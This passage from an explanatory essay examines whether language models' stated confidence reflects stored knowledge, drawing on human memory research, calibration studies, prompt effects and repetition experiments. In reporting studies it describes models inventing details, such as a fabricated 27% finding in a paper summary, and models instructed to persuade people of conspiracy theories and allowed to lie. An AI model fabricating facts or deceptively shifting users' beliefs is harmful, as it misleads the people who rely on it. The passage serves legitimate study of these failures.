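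This was a small group of students at one university, but later work found similar results. Talarico and Rubin (2007), in *Flashbulb memories are special after all; in phenomenology, not accuracy*, followed Duke students for a year and again found that their belief in the accuracy of their memories declined only for everyday events. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* describes a ten-year study of September 11 memories in which people forgot many details in the first three years and few after that, while their confidence stayed high. *Flashbulb Memory*, a recent overview by Talarico (2024), concludes that errors are as common in flashbulb memories as in ordinary ones.

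### Does a seeming justify belief?

Suppose a student vividly remembers hearing the news from Mike, when it was really Sue. According to the philosopher Michael Huemer's principle of phenomenal conservatism, if something seems true to you, you thereby have at least some justification for believing it, unless you have a reason for doubt. By this principle, the student has some justification for believing it was Mike, but would lose some of it on reading about Talarico and Rubin's results.

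This view is attractive mainly because it explains how justification can get started. To check one memory, we rely on other memories, on what we see and on which inferences seem valid. If how things seem to us counted as evidence only after we had independently verified it, we could never verify anything.

Peter Markie objected to Huemer's principle with a case about two gold prospectors looking at the same nugget. It looks like gold to the expert, who has learned to recognize gold, and to the novice because the novice badly wants it to be gold. The principle gives both the same initial justification, but it seems wrong that wishful thinking could justify the novice's belief. Critics conclude that a seeming with a bad source doesn't justify a belief. A defender can answer that the novice doesn't know the wish is responsible and so has no reason to distrust how the nugget looks. Goldman's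 approach supports Markie's objection because it makes justification depend on the reliability of the process that produced the belief, whether or not the believer knows about it.

Someone buying the nugget doesn't have to settle this dispute. The buyer doesn't share the prospector's seeming and has only the prospector's word that the nugget is gold, so the buyer needs to know how often the prospector is right when calling something gold. Someone reading a model's answer is in the same position, even if Huemer is right and things can seem true to a model.

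### One fact in two wordings

No one knows whether processing feels easy to a language model, so this part of human fluency may not apply to models. Past exposure does have a similar effect, because training raises the probability of words that resemble text common in the training data. If most of that text is true, a high-probability statement about a well-covered subject is probably true as well.

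But token probability also depends on how common the wording is. If a sentence can express only one claim, its probability is a product of two others:

P(words) = P(claim) × P(words | claim)

Suppose that one model has stored the fact about the Boardwalk and gives a probability of 0.90 to naming Oasis. Another has no such fact, but gives 0.40 to Oasis because the band is famous. Both would often write "Oasis played their first gig there" and would rarely write "It was there that Oasis made their concert debut." With invented figures, and counting each sentence as ten tokens, the results might be:

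| Model and wording | P(claim) | P(words given claim) | P(words) | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the fact, common wording | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Has the fact, rare wording | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.50 |
| Guesses, common wording | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.81 |

The guess in common words scores far higher than the stored fact in rare words. It still scores higher after adjusting for length with the geometric mean, shown in the last column.

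Researchers have tried to remove the effect of wording from confidence scores. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, compared four scores on 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions, from up to 20 models. Claim-conditioned probability sorts the likely alternatives to each token by whether they would agree with or contradict the text, which should stop synonyms from counting against an answer. Another score, sampling agreement, was based only on the final answers of ten responses.

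Only the agreement score was well calibrated. Stated confidence, P(True) and claim-conditioned probability all did poorly. This fits the idea that the wording of a long answer obscures the model's confidence in a claim, but wording can't be the whole problem. In a separate experiment, Müller and colleagues had models reply with a single letter from A to D, which left no choice of phrasing. Many post-trained models still put nearly all their probability on one letter, whatever the question, so the probabilities did little to identify errors. Even the agreement score can't distinguish a stored fact from a habitual guess.

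In Gemma 3 27B, token probabilities explained only about a tenth of the variation in stated confidence, so that confidence probably doesn't depend mainly on fluency.

### Details without a source

A model can produce a detail without any stored fact to base it on, whereas a vivid flashbulb memory usually starts from a real experience, even if its details later change. Biographies normally give a date of birth, so a model writing a biography is likely to produce a date whether or not it has stored the right one. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday.

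*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an error Claude made when summarizing a paper that Illingworth had co-written about poetry workshops on environmental change. Claude claimed that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the study was qualitative, had nothing to do with memory and contained no such figure. Illingworth remarks that a number like 27% "makes a sentence feel checked." This is one person's experience, but the same problem is well documented in invented references, which can include an author, a title, a journal and a year.

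Bayes' theorem helps explain why detail alone is weak evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that a model has stored someone's birthday. Suppose also that the model gives an exact date 95% of the time when it has stored the birthday and 90% of the time when it hasn't. Seeing an exact date should then raise the reader's estimate only to 71%.

A *correct* date is strong evidence that the model has stored the birthday. If the model gives the right date 90% of the time for a stored birthday, and guesses uniformly among 365 days when it hasn't stored one, a correct date raises the chance of storage to about 0.999. The more specific a claim is, the harder it is to get right by luck. But the reader has to look up the birthday to know that the date is correct, and then no longer needs the model's answer.

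Exact detail would be better evidence that a model has stored a fact if models declined to answer or became vaguer when they lacked one. A careful person who doesn't know a birthday might offer only the decade. Brzezinka's Polish models almost never gave vaguer answers like this, even for obscure or invented athletes. Researchers could measure how strong this evidence is for a given model by sorting facts by whether the model has stored them, as Calderon and colleagues did, and counting how often it gives exact details in each group.

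Asking a model the same question again can help show whether a detail is stored, because invented details often change between attempts. This check works best when a question has many plausible answers and none is an obvious guess, so it is more useful for birthdays than for birthplaces.

### What convinces readers

Talarico and Rubin cite Bell and Loftus's finding that even a few trivial details make a spoken account seem more accurate. Length seems to have a similar effect on people who read answers from models. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues had people judge how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

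A study of real conversations provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate climate claims and found its answers more credible when the text was semantically richer. This is only a correlation, and differences between participants, such as age and acceptance of the scientific consensus, mattered more.

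Conversational style can also increase trust. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports on an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong." Sundar suggests that a reply to a person's exact question seems tailored to it.

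Readers can notice some fabrications. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed people genuine answers, answers with a minor fabrication and answers with a major one. People rated the genuine answers as the most accurate and those with major fabrications as the least. The minor fabrications were harder to catch, and a model produces this kind of error when it has stored who someone is but generates one false achievement.

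Falsehoods are even harder to recognize when a model argues for them at length. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially change average belief in both directions, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective than arguing for it. Participants rated the models that promoted the conspiracy as more informative. The researchers told the models which side to take and allowed them to lie, so the results concern persuasion, not ordinary mistakes. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and correcting participants afterward reversed the effect on their beliefs.

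Footnotes let a reader check an answer, but they can also reassure a reader who doesn't follow them. *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (Eickhoff, 2026) describes a chatbot's polished answer about alternative cancer clinics in which some claims were unfounded and the footnotes led nowhere.

We have other ways of judging a source, but they work poorly for chatbots. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use with more familiar sources and argues that chatbots pose a new kind of problem. This is partly because good prose used to take effort and some knowledge of the subject. Someone who wrote fluently about the early history of Oasis, with dates and venues, had probably read about it, but a model can write equally well about a gig that never took place.

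Steyvers and colleagues also changed the explanations to express more doubt when the model's internal confidence was lower. People then estimated the model's accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The wording of an answer can therefore carry useful information if it is tied to a signal inside the model.

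## How far can the wording of a prompt raise stated confidence?

A prompt can also change how confident a model sounds by praising it, ordering it to be sure of itself or setting the scale for its rating. None of this affects what the model has stored. If a compliment turns "Oasis, 80%" into "Oasis, 95%," the extra 15 points have no basis in stored information.

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with token probability in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They used eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and two tasks with free-form answers. In the classification tasks, each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10 in the same reply, and the researchers recorded the probability the model had assigned to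 that option.

The study used three measures to compare a model's confidence rating with the probability it gave its answer. Association is the correlation between the two across questions. The gap is the difference between them after the rating is converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The third measure is calibration. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, if it gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and rates them 8, 9 and 10, the association is perfect but the gap is 0.3 every time.

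The average association was weak (r = 0.135), accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings. The link looked much stronger (r = 0.48) when the researchers compared average scores for each combination of task, model and prompt. Much of that was because post-trained models tended to score higher on both measures. Among post-trained models alone, the correlation between averages was about zero.

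| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Association (r) | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Size of the gap | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The difference in association could be due to chance, but post-trained models had clearly worse calibration.

The free-form tasks come closer to testing recall. Zhang and colleagues compared confidence ratings on these tasks with how much the meaning varied among five sampled answers. Across ten post-trained models, the association ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on trivia questions but never exceeded 0.25 on questions about a passage in the prompt. The researchers suggest the difference arises because trivia questions have clearer answers.

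### Praise, criticism and a toaster

Zhang's group then added short remarks before the task. Some were approving, such as "You are a genius." Others were critical ("That's total crap") or irrelevant ("Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy"). A further prompt told the model to make sure its rating "reflects the softmax probabilities from your final-layer logits," meaning its own token probabilities. These are the averages for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

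| Added text | Average confidence, out of 10 | Association with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to match token probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Approval raised confidence by 3.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100, the irrelevant remarks by 2.3, and insults by 1.8. The approval itself may therefore account for only about 1.5 points, with the rest coming from the presence of extra text. The instruction to match token probabilities made no significant difference. The models read the remarks before answering, so some of their answers may have changed along with their ratings.

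Unlike these remarks, the prompts in *SteerConf* (2025) tell the model how confident to sound, with five levels from very cautious to very confident. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reproduces the strongest prompt, which tells the model to "tend to give high confidence on almost all of the answers." If a model fully obeyed, its stated confidence would be uninformative, like that of the imaginary model prompted to sound certain.

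*SteerConf* collects ratings under all five instructions, then combines their average with measures of how consistent the ratings and answers were. It doesn't aim to inflate confidence. Miao and Ungar got better calibration in every model they tested by steering with their accuracy probe, but that probe had the advantage of being trained on graded answers.

### When does inflation affect ranking?

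A prompt can make a model badly overconfident without making its confidence any worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right. It states 50% for 30 of them (12 right), 65% for 40 (24 right) and 80% for 30 (24 right). A prompt then raises every rating by the same amount, up to a maximum of 100%:

| Increase | Stated values | Average confidence | Gap from accuracy | AUROC |
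|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50%, 65%, 80% | 65% | 5 points | 0.675 |
| 15 points | 65%, 80%, 95% | 80% | 20 points | 0.675 |
| 35 points | 85%, 100%, 100% | 95.5% | 35.5 points | 0.625 |
| 50 points | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | 40 points | 0.5 |

An increase of 15 points quadruples the gap but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order. With an increase of 35 points, the top two groups both reach 100%, so their ratings no longer distinguish them. An increase of 50 points gives every answer the same rating.

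The same arithmetic applies to grounding, which is whether stated confidence depends on stored information. If a model states 80% confidence when it has stored the Boardwalk fact, and a copy without the fact states 50%, a prompt that adds 15 points to both leaves the difference at 30 points. The stated confidence is too high, but it still depends on the fact. If the prompt raises both to 100%, stated confidence no longer depends on the fact.

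Approving remarks in the prompt halved the association between the models' confidence ratings and token probability. An equal shift in every rating would have left that association unchanged, so the remarks changed some ratings more than others. The ratings already averaged 8.43 out of 10, so they had little room to rise without bunching together. Zhang's group didn't report whether the ratings also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

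#### A channel that loses information

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" between a model's internal confidence and the number a user reads. If a model is 60% sure of one answer and 90% sure of another but rates both 9 out of 10, the user can't tell that it is less sure of the first.

Their regression analysis fits this description. An increase of one standard deviation in the spread of the ratings went with an association that was 0.19 standard deviations stronger, but also with a gap that was 0.78 standard deviations larger. Varied ratings therefore help with ranking, but calibration needs separate attention. These are correlations, and the researchers don't claim that forcing a model to vary its ratings would improve them.

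The confidence ratings in a prompt's examples can also reduce the spread of a model's own ratings. Models without post-training usually need a few worked examples to learn the format, and here each example included a rating. The models' ratings varied less when two examples had the same rating, and a very high example rating pushed them toward 8 to 10. Examples with close but different ratings worked better, and the researchers settled on 5 and 6 for one prompt and 4 and 5 for another. They chose these values using three of the eight classification tasks, so the weak average association comes from prompts they had already tuned.

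Finer ratings can be useful even when they are poorly calibrated. Zhang's group sampled 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 nano. The most common answer was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each answer by one of three confidence phrases raised this to 75.3%, and weighting by a score from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%.

The lossy-channel description is incomplete. A remark about a toaster raised the ratings, so something other than the model's confidence in its answer also affects the number. The circuits that favor high numbers regardless of the answer may also affect it.

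### Round numbers and rating scales

Models use few of the values on a confidence scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common ratings made up 78 to 92% of the total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, which it gave on 42% of questions, and it was right on 85% of those.

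Smaller models' confidence ratings can be even more extreme. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave seven models 524 trivia questions, and on average 91.7% of their numerical ratings were at or near the maximum. Offering ten categories instead of numbers didn't solve the problem.

Dai and Wang tested whether other scales would make the confidence ratings more informative. Their main measure was the M-ratio, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to how well its task performance should allow. A value of 1 means the confidence captures all the available information, and 0 means it captures none.

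| Model | 0 to 5 | 0 to 20 | 0 to 100 | 60 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

The scale from 0 to 20 did best for every model, though its advantage over 0 to 100 was only 0.03 to 0.07. Part of that advantage may come from the method, because Dai and Wang counted a rating as high if it was above a fixed share of the scale, such as 90%. On a scale from 0 to 5, only a 5 qualifies, while on a scale from 0 to 20, both 19 and 20 do.

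Most of GPT-5.2's apparent gain in calibration on the general knowledge questions came from how the researchers grouped its answers. When they grouped answers into equal ranges of confidence, the expected calibration error fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with the shorter scale. When they put equal numbers of answers in each group, it fell only from 0.051 to 0.048.

Raising the bottom of the scale made the ratings bunch even more tightly near the top. On a scale where 60 means no confidence and 100 means certainty, 50% confidence corresponds to a rating of 80, but the models didn't adjust their ratings this way. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings covered little more than one point.

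The models also preferred round numbers on unusual scales. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 possible values are multiples of five, but the models chose one of them 58 to 68% of the time. They also gave numbers clearly outside the scale, in 9% of replies for GPT-5.2 and up to 21% for Qwen3-30B. Changing the maximum from 100 to 97 lowered every model's M-ratio by 0.02, perhaps because "100" is a familiar way to express certainty. A habit of writing particular numbers explains these results better than careful self-assessment does.

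### Rewording the question about confidence

Researchers have to keep the answer fixed to isolate the effect of the request for a rating. In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues did this with the 99 trivia questions they had used to compare confidence scores. They first asked each model how likely its answer was to be true. In two separate prompts, they then asked for the probability that the answer was correct and the probability that it was incorrect, and subtracted the latter from 100%.

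| Model | New question | Average change in confidence | Answers that crossed 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Chance of being correct | 8.4 points | 9 of 99 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Chance of being incorrect | 4.3 points | 4 of 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Chance of being correct | 5.3 points | 4 of 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Chance of being incorrect | 6.6 points | 6 of 99 |

These averages measure the size of the changes but not their direction, so they don't show that rewording inflates confidence. The new questions also didn't consistently help or hurt the ranking. Asking for the chance of being correct raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered Claude's from 0.959 to 0.927. With so few errors, these differences could easily be due to chance. Some of the changes in Claude's ratings may also be random variation, because the researchers couldn't set its temperature and didn't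 report how much its ratings changed when they repeated the same prompt.

Still, a developer who shows answers with stated confidence above 80% and sends the rest for checking would treat 4 to 9% of answers differently if only the prompt's wording changed.

#### When wording makes little difference

Rewording the instruction to answer had almost no effect on stated confidence in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models on four sets of factual questions. The researchers used ten wordings, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question," and compared the confidence ratings when the answer's meaning stayed the same. The ratings for a question had an average standard deviation of 1.4 points. When the researchers varied the request for a rating instead, the average standard deviation was 8.7 points.

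The difference makes sense, because rewording the first instruction usually left both the answer and the request for a rating unchanged. Ratings agreed fairly well when Xia and colleagues replaced "probability" with "certainty" in that request or switched between numerical scales. They agreed less when the models had to choose from phrases such as "Almost No Chance" and "Highly Likely," and models with up to 32 billion parameters had particular trouble when each phrase was labeled with a letter. When Dai and Wang asked GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster, its M-ratio only moved from 0.94 to 0.93.

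Stable ratings aren't necessarily informative, since a model that always outputs 95% is perfectly stable. Xia's group found that stated confidence also changed very little when a model gave answers with different meanings to the same question. In a simulation, they scored answers only by the difficulty of the question, and these scores had almost perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.83. Confidence can therefore score well on the usual measures and be stable across prompts without depending on whether the model has stored the answer it gives.

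Stated confidence can also vary widely on a single question even when the average is stable. A Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave the same answer to a question about titanium under all ten wordings of the instruction, but it stated full confidence under five of them and none under the other five.

Asking for a different kind of response has a much larger effect than replacing a word. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compared ratings from 0 to 100 with five labels, from "certain" to "no idea." The correlation was only 0.126, although both were meant to measure the same thing. In a third format, the models could answer or pass, gaining one point for a right answer and losing two for a wrong one. Answering gains points on average when the chance of being right is above two-thirds, but the models passed on 27% of the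 questions for which they had rated their confidence at 90 or higher. The numerical ratings could hardly have matched the other formats closely, since 13,121 out of 15,000 were 90 or higher.

The circuits behind inflated ratings may help explain why small changes in wording have limited effects. Zhao and colleagues reworded the confidence question in three ways for Qwen2.5-3B and traced the components that pushed the model toward high numbers. For each rewording, six to eight of the top ten components were the same as for the original question. The size of the effect varied more. Replacing a wrong answer with the correct one reduced the model's preference for high numbers by 10.6 when the prompt asked "How certain are you that it is correct?" and by 3.4 when it asked "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" The model seems to use mostly the same components for a new wording, but more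 or less strongly.

### Whose answer is it?

One of the largest effects comes from telling the model that an answer is its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, took multiple-choice questions and presented each of the four options in turn as the answer. In one version the option appeared in the model's own earlier reply, and in the other it appeared in the user's message. The model then rated how confident it was that the answer was correct. The table gives the average increase when the answer appeared as the model's own:

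| Model | Rating as a percentage | Rating in words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 points | 24 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 points | 3 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 20 points | 42 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 35 points | 46 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12 points | 27 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32 points | 20 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 points | 22 points |

For the six open models, stated confidence rose by an average of 18 points for percentages and 27 for words, far more than the 3.8 points from praise. The increase for percentages was nearly as large (about 17 points) on a version of the questions without listed options, so the multiple-choice format doesn't explain it.

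Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias." They suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a reason to trust it, since otherwise it would have given a different one. That would make sense if the model had chosen the answer, but the researchers inserted every option, three-quarters of them wrong, so the increase depended only on how the prompt presented the answer. The prompts also differed in other small ways, such as asking about "your answer" or "the answer," and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

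The ratings weren't coherent in either version. Only one of the four options can be right, so the model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, the total was 198 to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers and 135 to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

One recommendation is to present a model's answer as the user's before asking for a rating. This reduces overconfidence without retraining, but it doesn't guarantee that the ratings will better separate right answers from wrong ones, because both generally received similar ratings whether the answer was presented as the user's or the model's. But for some wrong answers, the models stated close to 0% confidence when the answer was presented as the user's and up to 60% when it was presented as their own. In these cases, the models had enough information to reject the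 answer, but presenting it as their own kept much of that information from affecting the rating.

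## Does repetition raise confidence without adding information?

Repetition affects a language model differently in training and in a prompt. In training, each encounter with a claim can adjust the model's weights, so repetition can help the model store the claim. A model trained on many accounts of Oasis's first gig may be able to name the Boardwalk as the venue in any later conversation. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged. If a user writes "Oasis first played at the Boardwalk" five times, the model can use the sentence for the rest of the conversation, but the last four copies add no information.

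In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment that repeated statements in the model's prompt. They had considered training the model further on the statements, but decided that this would be more like learning facts at school than like hearing a claim a few minutes earlier.

Repetition in training doesn't make a claim true either, so a model's confidence in a mistake it has memorized can be grounded but misleading.

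### What is a repeated report worth?

How much a second or third report should raise confidence depends on whether it could have been wrong independently of the first. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) work this out in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* for reports that are each right 65% of the time. Suppose a question has two possible answers that are equally likely at first. One report raises the odds of the answer it supports to 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.86 to 1. Three independent reports that agree raise them to 1.86³, about 6.4 to 1, a probability of 86%. If the second and third reports are exact copies of the first, the probability should stay at 65%.

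There are also cases in between, such as three people who heard the same rumor but might each have misremembered it. The table uses Shao and colleagues' weights for three agreeing reports from one source:

| Correlation between the reports' errors | Number of independent reports they are worth | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
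| 1 (exact copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

### The illusory truth effect in people

People tend to rate a claim as truer when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated it in 1977 by having college students rate 60 statements over three sessions, two weeks apart, and repeating some of them across sessions. The students rated the repeated statements as truer, whether they were true or false. In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition can make a claim seem truer even when it contradicts something people already know.

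The usual explanation is that people take the fluency of a familiar statement as a sign of truth. Griffin and colleagues note that, in this research, more repetitions strengthen the effect and a longer gap before the test weakens it. They also note that repetition doesn't raise people's rating of a statement if they judged whether it was true the first time they saw it.

Familiarity can also make people like something more or think it more important (the mere exposure effect). A higher truth rating could therefore be part of a general preference for familiar things. To test this, researchers need to check whether repetition raises truth ratings more than other ratings.

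### Why repeated text becomes more probable

Researchers noticed a more basic effect of repetition because older language models often got stuck writing the same sentence over and over. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, studied this in a 750-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia articles. They gave the model a sentence many times in a row and measured the probability of each word in each new copy. For example, they could compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

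A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it leveled off. It rose fastest for sentences that were already fairly probable, as a model's own output usually is. Once a model has repeated itself, another repetition becomes even more likely.

The same increase occurred with strings of random words, which make no claim, so it can't depend on the model finding the text more believable. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a shortcut of finding an earlier passage that matches the current one and copying the word that came next. Only about 0.02% of the sentences in the training articles immediately repeated the one before, so the model doesn't learn this by imitating people who repeat whole sentences.

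Repeating a sentence can raise the probability a model gives its tokens without adding any information. This doesn't show that stated confidence rises too, because a model can predict that a sentence will appear again without rating it as true. The effect also depends on training. Xu and colleagues reduced it by training the model to give repeated sentences lower probabilities.

### Truth ratings after a news feed

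Griffin and colleagues tested whether repetition also affects a model's judgments of truth. They compared 1,000 people with 1,000 participants simulated by text-davinci-003, a since-retired version of GPT-3. Each participant rated statements such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome" for truth, interest, importance or sentiment, then rated a second set that included some of the same statements. In both people and the model, earlier exposure raised truth ratings but not the other three. As in the earlier research, truth ratings didn't rise if participants had already rated the statement for truth.

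Newer models don't all behave this way. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, used the same 100 statements to test three small open models and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. They asked each model to act as a social media user and showed it five news feeds, one after another, with four posts in each. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other 15 posts appeared only once. In the same conversation, the model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7.

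The researchers ran this for each statement with ten different sets of surrounding posts, three times each, and separately for truth, importance, interest and sentiment. They tested the open models at two temperatures and GPT-5-nano at one, which gave 336,000 ratings in total. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones:

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
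|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings more than its other ratings, so Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that it shows a genuine illusory truth effect. Qwen's truth ratings rose by about as much, but its importance ratings rose even more, which looks more like mere exposure. Llama rated repeated statements as slightly truer but less important, less interesting and less positive. For GPT-5-nano, repetition had no significant effect on truth or importance ratings and lowered interest ratings.

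The distinction between Gemma and Qwen is less clear than these labels suggest. Gemma's importance and sentiment ratings also rose substantially, so some of its truth effect may come from a general preference for familiar statements. Whatever the cause, Qwen's truth ratings would still mislead someone who relied on them by about a point on a seven-point scale.

The average increase also hides a difference between plausible and implausible statements. For each model, Bouleimen and colleagues fitted a line relating a statement's rating when new, r, to its rating when repeated, r′:

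r′ = r + offset + (r − 4) × tilt

At the higher temperature, Gemma's truth ratings had an offset of 0.868 and a tilt of −0.365. By this formula, repetition raises a rating of 2 to about 3.6 but a rating of 6 only to about 6.1, which shrinks the gap between them from 4 points to about 2.5. Repetition therefore raises both ratings and makes them less sensitive to whatever caused Gemma to rate one statement lower than the other, which may include stored information.

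Repetition, the choice of model and the type of rating together explained only 6.4% of the variation. The statements themselves accounted for about 24%, and the surrounding posts for about 25%. Temperature made no significant difference.

These truth ratings concern someone else's statements, not the model's own answers, so they aren't confidence reports. A model role-playing a social media user might also give the ratings it expects from such a person. The results still show that a judgment about truth can change without new evidence, and that this effect varies greatly between models.

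### Repeating a false claim

A false claim in a prompt can make a model less certain at first and more certain later. Fastowski and Kasneci (2024), in *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, took trivia questions that each of four models had answered correctly, and added a false statement before the question. For example, the prompt might claim that Alfred Hitchcock directed *2001: A Space Odyssey*, then ask who directed it. The false statement appeared once, twice, five times or ten times. These are the shares of questions the models still got right:

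| Copies of the false statement | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 98.2% | 100% | 82.9% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 78.1% | 51.6% | 35.9% |
| 2 | 75.9% | 64.2% | 35.2% | 23.1% |
| 5 | 71.0% | 59.2% | 28.7% | 18.2% |
| 10 | 68.7% | 57.8% | 26.5% | 15.8% |

Fastowski and Kasneci measured uncertainty from token probabilities, so their results don't directly concern stated confidence. A single false statement generally made the models more uncertain, but as the number of copies grew, all four models became steadily more certain of their wrong answers. This result contradicts Bouleimen and colleagues' summary of the study, that repeated false information increases uncertainty, and the caption to the study's opening illustration, which suggests the same.

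Competition between two answers would explain why uncertainty rises and then falls. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model initially gives Kubrick a probability of 95% and Hitchcock 5%. One copy of a false statement might bring both to 50%, and ten copies might bring Kubrick to 10% and Hitchcock to 90%. The entropy (the spread of the probabilities) would go from 0.20 to 0.69 and back down to 0.33. The model would be fairly certain of Kubrick at the beginning and of Hitchcock at the end. A study that tested only one or two copies might detect only the rise in uncertainty.

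The models had probably stored most of these facts, since they had answered the questions correctly without answer options. Their growing certainty about Hitchcock came from the prompt, not from stored information. Some of the change may have been compliance with the user. When asked for a "true" answer, GPT-4o still got 81.0% right after ten copies, compared with 68.7% otherwise. The request helped Llama very little.

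Fastowski and Kasneci also tried unrelated statements, such as one about the invention of video recorders. These produced the highest uncertainty but reduced accuracy much less. In the experiments by Zhang's group, however, an irrelevant remark about a toaster slightly raised stated confidence.

#### Can models discount copies?

Rewording one argument can persuade a language model more than adding new ones. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions on disputed subjects, along with up to ten documents that opposed their initial answer. Depending on the model, the answer changed in 63 to 68% of cases when the documents were different, and in 70 to 77% when they were paraphrases of a single document. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect.

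When an answer did change, however, it took fewer different documents than paraphrases, an average of 1.3 to 1.5 compared with 1.7 to 2.2. A second independent source evidently added something that restatement did not, but continued restatement eventually changed more answers. Repetition may not be the whole explanation, because paraphrasing might also make an argument clearer.

*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) compares prompts containing three pieces of evidence with prompts that also contain exact copies of that evidence. The copies shifted the results by more than a negligible amount in all eight combinations of model and subject.

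Some current models can avoid treating repetition as new evidence when they have the necessary information. Shao and colleagues told four models how reliable a set of reports was and how closely the reports from each source depended on one another, then asked for a probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave a new report the right amount of extra weight compared with an exact copy. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse. When the reports from each source were copies, telling it to count each source only once reduced its mean squared error by 0.030, so its root-mean-square error without the instruction must have been at least 17 percentage points.

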